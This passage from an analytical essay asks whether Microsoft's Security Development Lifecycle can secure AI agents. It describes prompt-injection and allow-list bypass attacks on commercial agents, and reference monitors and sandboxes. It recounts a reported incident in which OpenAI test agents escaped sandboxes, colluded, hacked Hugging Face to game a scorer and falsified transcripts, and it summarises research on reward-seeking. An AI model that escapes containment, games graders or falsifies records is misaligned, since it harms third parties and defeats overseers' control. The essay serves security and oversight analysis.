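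The criterion for shipping is harder to set than it was for Windows because a model's behavior varies from run to run. RAMPART, one of Microsoft's two free tools, lets developers turn an attack into a test that they rerun whenever they change the agent. The test can run many times and pass if the agent behaves safely in a large enough share of runs, which is at least 80 percent in Microsoft's example.

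That would be far too low for the invoice agent. If each poisoned invoice independently had a one-in-five chance of working, a fraudster who sent ten would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one paid. A stricter standard takes a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that an attack works less than 1 percent of the time, the team would need about 300 runs in which it never worked, and they would still know little about how often a differently worded attack would work.

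The criterion would be better if it rested mostly on the permissions. The payment service must refuse an unverified account every time, whatever request the model sends, and developers can test that rule as they would any other code. They can then use repeated trials to test what the payment service can't check, such as whether the agent pays a genuine supplier the right amount.

Microsoft would also make observability a condition of release. In its example, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent returns a page containing hidden instructions, and the email agent follows them and forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Ordinary monitoring shows no errors, because every component is running normally. The invoice agent should therefore not ship until its developers can trace any payment back to the email that prompted it, the tools the agent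 called and the permissions it had at the time.

Finally, a reviewer from outside the team examines the agent. Most of the questions from Microsoft's Final Security Review carry over easily, such as which inputs the team has attacked and whether any component has more rights than it needs. The reviewer would review the bugs the developers had decided not to fix, send the agent poisoned invoices the developers had never seen, and check that an administrator could stop the agent halfway through a batch of payments. If several attacks succeeded, the developers would return to the threat model.

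The timing of the review carries over less well. Microsoft's reviewers needed code that had almost stopped changing, but an agent's behavior can change whenever the model's supplier updates it, even if the team hasn't touched its own code. Rerunning the automated tests after each update helps, although they cover only attacks that somebody has already thought of. A company that adopted the process would need a rule for which updates are big enough to require a new review.

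### Who can stop a release at a lab

AI labs already do work that resembles parts of the SDL. Their risk frameworks set out which dangers they look for and how they respond, somewhat like a company-wide threat model. Pre-release evaluations and red teams serve the same purpose as the verification phase. Labs also publish reports on new models, called *system cards*, that describe the threats they considered, the test results and the safeguards.

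At OpenAI, evaluators and red teams supply evidence, and others decide what to do with it. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, evaluations indicate whether a model may have crossed a risk threshold, and expert red-teaming can help confirm or correct the result. The final determination is a "holistic judgment." OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to recording why it considers the risk acceptable.

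OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a role similar to the SDL advisor's. The document is older, but OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group advises leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The group therefore has less power than an SDL advisor, who could block a release unless executives overruled the decision.

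A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. The *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had used its authority to delay models. The final decision is therefore further removed from the people who want to ship than it was under Microsoft's appeals procedure.

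Anthropic rewrote its risk framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, go further than system cards because they assess the overall risk and explain why the company decided to proceed. They also assess *marginal risk*, which is how much Anthropic's own models add to the risk from the industry as a whole. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk being low, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it, so either could block a release.

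Since April, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a separate section on the procedures for these reviews, including the reviewers' access.

A system card cannot block anything, but it gives outsiders some information about how the company reached its decision, which the SDL did not require. In 2024 Anthropic even listed its own lapses, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Anthropic disclosed the change, but the change also shows how easily a company can relax its own rules.

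The labs' frameworks are much narrower than the SDL. OpenAI's covers severe harm, such as a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An agent that paid a fraudster $40,000 would fall far below that level. The SDL covered nearly all of Microsoft's software, so labs that adopted the same process would have to review each agent product as well as each frontier model.

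Other companies would need such reviews too. Microsoft points out that most organizations build their agents from ready-made models and tools, and that two organizations can start with the same model and end up with very different security. Companies can use existing standards for some of the work. The Frontier Model Forum says the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is still relevant to the infrastructure on which agents run. NIST published a supplement to the framework for generative AI in 2024. But the Forum also says that existing security frameworks were not designed with agents' new problems in mind.

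### The shortage of expertise

A mandate for secure development works only if developers know how to carry it out. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they do. In 2025 the IBM Research team attacked two commercial agent products whose developers had worked under stricter coding standards and formal reviews than most open-source projects have. They ran their own commands on the servers behind both products.

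The first product helped programmers fix bugs reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone who could see a project could file a report, and when the project's owner tagged the report, the assistant read it and proposed a fix. The testers hid instructions inside a link with no visible text, so the owner saw an ordinary report while the assistant also received the hidden instructions.

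The assistant could run only commands on an approved list. Two of them, *find* and *sed*, have little-known features that run other commands, and the developers had blocked one such feature in *find* but missed another. The testers used the missed feature to take control of the environment that hosted the assistant. From there they could reach stored copies of code from other projects that used it.

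The second product, a platform on which users could build their own agents, let them run any Python code on the company's servers with little isolation. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. Files also stayed on the system between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

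Afterward, the testers asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team said that a user who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." The team had based its approved list on commands the agent often used in benchmark tests. It had also assumed that the company's cloud system was secure because other applications had run there safely. But the monitoring did not flag the attack, because the commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

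Eykholt and colleagues conclude that agents' attack surfaces have outgrown the expertise of typical developers. They want researchers to go beyond mandates and supply ready-made protection, such as a hardened *sandbox* that a developer could add with a simple call. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach.

The tests covered only two products, and the paper does not describe what their formal reviews checked, so it is unclear whether a review as thorough as Microsoft's would have found the same flaws. It might well have found some, since Microsoft's reviewers looked for excessive rights and had major releases attacked before they shipped.

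Microsoft met a similar shortage in the 2000s partly by building expertise into tools such as PREfast, and supporters of the process can point to similar tools for agents. With RAMPART, developers specify what their agent should and shouldn't do, and the tool supplies the attacks and evaluates the results. Clarity, the other free tool, asks the questions an experienced architect or safety engineer would ask before anyone writes code, and uses several AI reviewers to look for possible failures. At its developer conference in June, Microsoft announced more security features for developers' everyday tools (Microsoft, 2026) and introduced a kit for confining agents on Windows (Microsoft, 2026).

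Someone still has to specify what the tools enforce. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps. It offers sandboxes and detailed lists of what the agent may do, but the rules apply at several levels and override one another in complicated ways. Users can easily weaken the protection by mistake, and an automatic audit may miss the error because the rules are valid but don't match what the user wanted.

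A good sandbox would have limited the damage from the attack on the GitHub assistant, but it would not stop the invoice agent from sending money to a fraudster through the payment service it has permission to use. Someone who knows how the company pays its suppliers has to write the rule against paying unverified accounts, and a reviewer has to check that it is there.

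## The case that the architecture has to change first

A payment service that refuses to pay unverified accounts protects the invoice agent's owner however badly the model behaves. People who put architecture first want most of an agent's security to work this way. They doubt that any review process can make an agent safe while the model decides how to use all of its access based on whatever text it reads. They also think Microsoft's gains depended on a new operating system and on years spent moving customers to it.

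### Windows 95 and Windows NT

Windows 95 let any program do almost anything to any file on the computer, including Windows's own files. Second Thoughts traces this to MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system of the early 1980s, with which Windows 95 had to stay compatible. Removing this access would have broken thousands of programs whose developers relied on it.

That left Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocking one technique at a time. Early viruses added their code to the end of a legitimate program, so antivirus software began to look for program files that had grown longer. The Chernobyl virus then hid its code in small unused spaces inside the file, which kept the file the same length. By one estimate it infected 60 million computers. A code review would not have helped much, because reviews look for mistakes and the openness was part of the design.

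Second Thoughts says that Microsoft never fixed Windows 95 and instead moved its customers to Windows NT, a different operating system. On NT, files could carry a list of who was allowed to open them, and each program ran with the rights of a particular account. The move took until the 2000s, when Windows XP, which belonged to the NT family, became common.

The history doesn't fit this argument neatly. Windows NT went on sale in 1993, two years before Windows 95, so Microsoft did not design it in response to Windows 95's viruses. Code Red also attacked Windows 2000, another member of the NT family. Those servers already had the better foundation, but idq.dll, the component Code Red exploited, still ran with full rights.

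Windows NT made it possible to limit a program's rights, but Microsoft's engineers moved many services to accounts with fewer rights only during the security work after the memo. The same work would have achieved little on Windows 95, which had no real way to restrict a program's rights. The episode therefore supports changing the architecture first, but it gives no reason to think that a good architecture is enough.

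Agents also lack an equivalent of Windows NT. *Second Thoughts* points out that secure operating systems were a mature science by 1995, so Microsoft's problem was moving to one. Nobody knows how to make an AI system secure by design, even in principle. Existing methods either severely restrict what an agent can do or only make attacks harder.

There may be less time to find a secure architecture for agents than there was for personal computers, which went 10 to 15 years before viruses became a serious problem. When Second Thoughts made this comparison, it knew of no attacks on agents outside controlled tests. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) reports that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw assistant in February 2026, three months after the assistant's release.

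### One channel for instructions and data

Prompt injection looks like an architectural problem because of how an agent passes text to its model. The program that runs the agent keeps a single list of messages, which starts with the developer's instructions, notes about the user, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. After each tool call, the program adds the result to this list and sends the whole list back to the model. The model therefore receives a web page the agent has fetched in the same list as the developer's instructions and the user's request.

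Developers can mark the page as outside material and train the model to ignore any instructions in it. But the model itself has to interpret the mark, and no separate mechanism stops it from obeying the page. Persistent attackers have consistently got past such marks, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations.

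The overflow in idq.dll depended on a similar mixing of code and data in memory. Later hardware let the operating system mark each region as writable or executable, but not both. An attacker can still overfill a buffer, but the processor won't run anything written there. Attackers learned to get around this by reusing code already in the program, though the researchers still regard the separation as a foundation of modern security.

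Security experts recommended this kind of separation to Microsoft in 2002. An essay on Schneier on Security about how to judge the company's progress listed "a rigid separation of data and code" first among its seven recommendations. Email had been safe from viruses while it was only text. Then Microsoft made its mail programs run commands embedded in messages, which made the Melissa and "I Love You" viruses possible. The essay asked Microsoft to remove that feature and to store Office macros, small programs that automate tasks, separately from documents.

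The essay gives the architectural view only partial support. It describes its list as "more about implementation than architecture" and advises Microsoft to start with simpler problems such as buffer overflows, because otherwise the company would never reach the hard ones. Its remedy for email also took little away from users, since few needed messages that could run programs. Agents, however, often need to follow instructions they find. For example, an agent learning to use an unfamiliar online service has to read and follow the documentation.

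Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. A fraudster can put a false account number in an invoice without adding any instruction, and an agent that treats the number as data may still send money to that account.

### What 99 percent resistance is worth

Labs train their models to resist prompt injection, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defenses in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks. The paper objects to relying on those defenses alone, because attackers repeatedly defeated similar ones in image-recognition models and still seem to succeed against language models without much extra effort.

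If a model resists 99 percent of attacks and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 99.996 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts. If the model resisted 99.9 percent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would still be 63 percent. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the model could fail on no more than about one attempt in 19,500.

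An attacker can easily make a thousand attempts by sending email automatically or leaving a comment on a page that thousands of agents read.

Independence means that the outcome of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next, which is rarely true in practice. Imagine a model that always resists 99 percent of possible wordings and always fails on the rest. An attacker who picks one wording and sends it 1,000 times has a 1 percent chance of success, because the attempts all fail or all succeed. An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings chosen at random again has a 99.996 percent chance. An attacker who uses each failure to improve the next attempt may need far fewer tries.

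If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, an average of 10 in 1,000 will succeed whether or not the attempts are independent, but dependence changes how the successes cluster. This matters to a company whose model runs millions of agents, because a wording that works on one agent may work on most of the others.

An attacker gains nothing by repeatedly attacking a correct rule in ordinary code. If the programmers made a mistake, the rule may fail every time, as idq.dll did, but they can find and fix the mistake.

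### Enforcing rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised) proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that might be hostile. The model can request any action, but a *reference monitor*, which is software outside the model, checks each request against a written policy and allows or refuses it before the action runs. If the monitor blocks a forbidden action, no security failure has occurred, whatever led the model to request it.

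The protection then depends on a smaller set of parts, the *trusted computing base*. It includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor, and all of them have to work correctly. The researchers draw on least privilege and four other established principles:

- **Tamper resistance:** nothing outside the trusted computing base can alter it.
- **Complete mediation:** the monitor checks every request, and there is no way around it.
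- **Secure information flow:** the policy governs where data may go after the agent has legitimately obtained it.
- **Human weak link:** the design allows for users who misread a permission request, administrators who set loose policies and developers who make mistakes.

They then examined eleven real attacks on agents, including products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. By their count, every attack broke at least two of the principles. All eleven involved a failure of secure information flow, six a failure of least privilege, three incomplete mediation, two tampering and two human error.

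The researchers chose attacks they considered representative and analyzed them afterward. They didn't rebuild the products to see whether the attacks would then fail. Their tally is good evidence that familiar principles can explain these failures, but weaker evidence that developers could have applied those principles without spoiling the products.

Information flow, the principle that all eleven attacks broke, is particularly hard to apply to a language model. The usual method labels each piece of data, for example as "private" or "from the web", and keeps the label attached as the data moves. A language model mixes everything it reads, so to be safe, its output must carry the labels of all its inputs. Soon every piece of data carries every label, and the labels are no longer useful for deciding what may leave the system.

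Writing the policy is also difficult. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent gets its task in a sentence, and the task may change along the way. Someone has to turn an instruction such as "don't share anything sensitive" into rules that a program can check. Another AI model could write the rules, but then the protection would again depend on a model's judgment. The researchers want a translation that people can verify, which they describe as an open problem.

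### Operating-system defenses in four agents

In a paper also from May 2026, Pirch and colleagues examined how many of an operating system's defenses carry over to AI agents. They compare the model to an untrusted user and the program around it to the *kernel*, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to the requests a program makes to the kernel.

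The researchers examined OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents. IronClaw's developers made security their main aim. Nanobot's developers kept the code short, with fewer than 6,000 lines in its core. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment.

| Operating-system defense | Counterpart in an agent | State of the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| One controlled route to files and devices | A fixed set of verified tools | NemoClaw restricts access to files and credentials, but an add-on can still replace a trusted tool |
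| Separate memory for each program | A separate context for each tool or user | None of the four has it |
| Sandboxing | A limited view of files, passwords and the network | NemoClaw confines the whole agent and IronClaw many of its tools; Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, and OpenClaw uses none by default |
| App permissions | Add-ons that declare what they need | IronClaw has four broad permissions; finer control is uncommon |
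| Network filtering | A list of sites and accounts the agent may contact | IronClaw limits the sites its tools can reach; NemoClaw filters more widely |
| Protected logs | Records that the agent can't rewrite | Most keep plain files that a malicious add-on could overwrite |
| Memory that holds code or data, not both | Separation of instructions from data | No reliable method exists |

Sandboxes, network filters and protected logs need relatively little change to work for agents, but separate memory needs more. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it requires, which they think is feasible. Only the separation of instructions from data has no dependable equivalent in agents. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend labeling untrusted material and checking the agent's actions outside the model.

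IronClaw's core is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory-safety flaws, a type of flaw that Microsoft's process never eliminated. Using Rust makes the core harder to break into but does nothing to prevent prompt injection.

The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent, mostly with the recommended default settings and with Nanobot's sandbox switched on. The attacks came through a malicious add-on or from another person who could message the agent, and an attack counted as successful if it worked once in three tries. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and one did not apply to Nanobot.

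The pattern of failures supports the architectural argument better than the totals do. Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as stored passwords and the agent's own code. The three sandboxed agents stopped 13 of 15 such attempts. Another five attacks crossed between users or between tools, where none of the agents had proper isolation. Of the 18 applicable attempts, 16 succeeded. On every agent, one user could extract another's conversations.

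Switching to another model made little difference. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model, and the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models also carried out most of the attacks without objection, though some attacks needed rewording and one failed on GPT-5.5 within the testing budget. The researchers think the agent's built-in instructions lead a model to be helpful and assume its surroundings are safe. Newer models may be more suspicious, but a model has little reason to object to sending a message when sending messages is its job.

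Some of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes. OpenClaw's security audit detected a dangerous command only when it was written one way, so an add-on could evade the check by changing the layout. Small errors also exposed IronClaw's settings and NemoClaw's hidden instructions. Code reviews and adversarial testing of the kind Microsoft required might well have caught these mistakes, so even a sound architecture would need something like the SDL.

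### What strict limits would cost

The main objection to strict limits is that they would remove what makes agents useful. People value a general-purpose agent because it can handle a vague request and work out the details. An agent that may never act on outside instructions can't learn from documentation, and one that may never send out private data can't give a customer the address they asked for. Microsoft faced the same kind of choice with Windows 95 and kept existing programs working.

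One reply is that web browsers solved a similar problem without banning anything useful, by restricting the powers of the code that web pages constantly load from strangers. An agent could likewise follow new instructions with less authority than its owner's. But an agent often can't tell where an instruction originated, while a browser can usually identify the address a piece of code came from.

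Developers can also allow controlled exceptions, such as permitting the release of one customer's address or letting the agent trust one supplier's documentation for one purpose. A person can approve these exceptions, and recent research has reduced the number of approvals needed by having the agent plan around the restrictions. Digital signatures could justify looser rules for some sources, although a signature proves only who wrote something. The 2002 essay on Schneier on Security made the same point in urging Microsoft to rely on sandboxes instead of signed code.

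Another option is to divide the work between the model and other software. In CaMeL, a research system, the model writes a plan and a separate program carries it out, checking each step against a policy. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox.

These replies show that developers can loosen strict limits in particular places, but none offers a general way to decide where. Strict limits will therefore hurt some products more than others. An agent that only pays invoices would lose little usefulness, while an assistant like OpenClaw, which people use for almost anything, would lose a great deal.

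A different objection is that capable models will break out of whatever confines them. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their sandboxes blocked direct access to the internet, but the agents could use a shared service that supplied software packages. That service made outside requests for them and let supposedly separate agents communicate.

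*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to incomplete mediation and excessive privilege, and denies that it proves containment is hopeless. That is a fair reading of what went wrong. But the missing check can always be identified afterward, and a company has to find every escape route before its agents do. The researchers acknowledge that this is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

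### Microsoft's advice in October 2026

Microsoft still requires the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and it now also tells customers to put controls outside the model. Its earlier *Beware of double agents* (2025) said companies should restrict and monitor their agents and use only agents trained to resist corruption. In its own environment, Microsoft did not permit agents it couldn't monitor.

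In October 2026 Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, wrote that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted" (quoted in Firoz 2026, *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses*). She said that developers train models to achieve results, which often leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what people intended. She also warned that agents may "collaborate and collude" without any attacker compromising them, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for security controls "sitting outside the model itself."

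Microsoft announced corresponding products on 19 October in a post titled *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). According to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026), the products assess the risk each agent poses and can stop it from making changes, require a person to intervene, or shut it down.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in this advice because it sells the safeguards. In *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, Neely (2026) discounts the warning for that reason but still takes it seriously, since companies rarely disparage products they have invested billions in.

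Microsoft also recommends Guardian Agents, AI agents that watch other agents and intervene when they see something suspicious. This is in some tension with the advice to distrust models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a model used as a monitor can also be attacked, and that an attacker can prepare one input to fool the agent and another to fool the monitor. A Guardian Agent may catch misbehavior that no written rule covers, but it can't guarantee a refusal the way ordinary code can.

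## The case that agent failures are not like software flaws

When Microsoft repaired idq.dll, its programmers could identify where the code failed to check the length of a web address. Anyone could confirm the flaw by sending an overlong address to an unpatched server. The patch added the check, and that attack no longer worked on patched servers. Much of the SDL assumes flaws of this kind, which reviewers can find, developers can reproduce and a patch can remove permanently.

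People who think agent failures are different argue that these assumptions don't hold when a model misbehaves. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so there is rarely a line of code for a programmer to correct. The same input can lead to a good action on one run and a bad one on the next, so developers may be unable to reproduce what a customer saw. They can train the model to stop, but this mainly makes the behavior rarer in situations that resemble the training, and it may return in others.

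They also argue that an agent can do damage without an attacker, either while carrying out its task or while pursuing an intermediate aim that nobody gave it. A threat model that lists only outsiders would leave out the agent.

Suppose the invoice agent pays one bill in 500 twice, though nobody has attacked it. When the developers rerun the bill that a customer complained about, the agent pays it once. They could reword the agent's instructions, but they couldn't tell from a few correct runs whether the new wording had helped. The company would lose some money and could probably get it back. In July 2026, agents did far more serious harm without being attacked.

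### The break-in at Hugging Face

To test how well several of its models could hack, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability to break into a program. As proof, the agent retrieves a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate instead, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one, according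 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find the answers to their tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs can't be broken into with the assigned vulnerability, so many agents had an impossible task. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without completing it. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail those who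 had cheated.

OpenAI had not actually included this check, as METR understands it. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. About 60 percent were mainly trying to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and often found the two motives hard to tell apart.

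Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset. In its search, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

The test made this behavior more likely than it would be in most products. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* nonetheless describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

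METR's evidence also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week of events, and could not run the main model. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of it, and they found that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did and reasonable evidence of why, but it can't show what in their training was responsible, because that question was outside the agreed scope.

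The incident involved an attacker from Hugging Face's perspective, but not from OpenAI's. No outsider attacked OpenAI or planted an instruction. Hugging Face faced an intruder that used exposed credentials and flaws in the company's software, and it ended the attack by cutting off access, as it would have done with a human. Hugging Face's threat model stays much the same, apart from the number and speed of the intruders. OpenAI needs to add its own agents to its threat model.

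### What a release review would have missed

Microsoft held its Final Security Review before release because software could not harm customers until they had it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation, which labs use to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing before deployment. A lab that adopted Microsoft's process would therefore need an independent review before running a dangerous test, as well as before releasing a product.

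A release review might never have covered the research model, since OpenAI did not plan to release it. But the other 5 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

In its technical report, OpenAI says that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident. If so, a reviewer who tested the finished product with its guardrails on could reasonably have approved it. But that approval would be little evidence of how the model behaves with the guardrails off. Labs sometimes have to switch them off to measure what a model can do, and the harm occurred while they were off for that purpose.

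Reviewers would also have had to be careful with the evidence because some agents, unlike Windows components, tried to change the record that reviewers would read. The agents assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read their transcripts, so some looked for ways to falsify them. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, and the agents almost always seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

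Other parts of the story would have been familiar to Microsoft's security team. OpenAI learned in late May that models in testing were using a flaw to reach the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Microsoft's product groups had given similar reasons for leaving flaws alone in 2001. OpenAI might have prevented the attack with a rule that such an alert halts the test until an independent team clears it. It could have followed that rule without understanding why the agents behaved as they did.

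### A tendency that comes from training

Labs train many of their agents through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, an automated *grader* scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the two kinds of model act the same way, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

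Other kinds of model have given correct answers for the wrong reasons. One system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had partly learned to recognize which hospital took them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two possibilities. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. If each copy did what the grader rewards according to its documents, the model was reward-seeking.

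Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much simpler, but a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see. It may also disbelieve the statement if it is implausible.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards task completion, and 24 percent when they said it rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

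The researchers found a similar trend to the promise task's across 14 coding evaluations, in which the documents described preferences about matters such as the style of quotation marks. As training continued, the model sided more often with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The model's choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. This difference is the best evidence that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, and not just more inclined to act on anything it had read.

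In a separate experiment, the researchers studied versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. These versions shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

Nobody at OpenAI had made a mistake comparable to the missing check in idq.dll. Each round of training raised the score, as intended, and a reviewer would not have found a faulty line in the training code. The grader might even have been a good one. The problem was what the model had learned to rely on, and the researchers could see it only by changing what the model believed about the grader and watching how its behavior changed.

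The o3 findings may not generalize far. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were not the model that customers used, and o3 is now old. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed preoccupied with a scorer, which looks like reward-seeking, but no one has shown that the cause was the same. OpenAI did find that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, The Next Web reports. According to CyberScoop, the company regarded the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

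The study also supports the case for keeping Microsoft's process. It turns a hidden tendency into a number that a lab can track during training. A lab could set a limit on that number and refuse to release a model that exceeded it, much as Microsoft refused to accept code until developers had fixed the security problems that PREfast flagged. The lab would know that the model needed attention, though it would know less about the cause than Microsoft's developers did.

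### Right most of the time

Results vary between runs even on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question several times.

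The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same models averaged about 86 percent. Yet given several chances, each of the five got every group right at least once, so they were able to answer the questions they sometimes missed. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

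These figures don't give the failure rate of a working agent. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved interpreting images. They also left out agents so that the results would reflect the model alone. An agent has more opportunities to fail because it takes many steps. If it got each of 20 steps right 97 percent of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would complete 54 percent of its tasks. Real agents often notice their errors and recover, so the true completion rate is probably higher. A developer has to measure that rate on whole tasks.

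If a team runs each test case only once before release, the score is accurate on average but doesn't show which cases the agent sometimes gets wrong. Running a case only once also makes repairs hard to confirm. In ordinary software, a developer usually reruns the test that failed, and if it passes, the repair worked. An agent that fails a case 3 percent of the time will pass a single rerun 97 percent of the time even if the repair did nothing.

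For the invoice agent that pays one bill in 500 twice, the equivalent number is about 1,500 runs. An automated system can do that many, and a company that sends thousands of payments a day has good reason to pay for them. But the runs would test only that one bill. The agent might still pay twice if a reminder were worded differently or an invoice were split across two pages.

### Whether a repair lasts

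OpenAI attempted an early repair in the Hugging Face case. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service that supplied them with software, and they were using it to leave one another messages. On 4 July their activity overloaded the service, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some of its evaluations, dealt with the vulnerability that had given the agents administrator rights, and on 6 July replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It approved new tests the next day. METR found that by 8 July the new agents were communicating again through a different feature of the same service, and by 13 July some had administrator credentials again.

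A believer in the third view would say that the failure came back in another form because OpenAI had repaired the software but left the agents' tendencies unchanged. A security engineer could answer that the repair was incomplete, because the service was not designed to keep its users apart, so closing one route left others open. Both descriptions are accurate, but the engineer would separate the users, while the believer in the third view would want to change the model.

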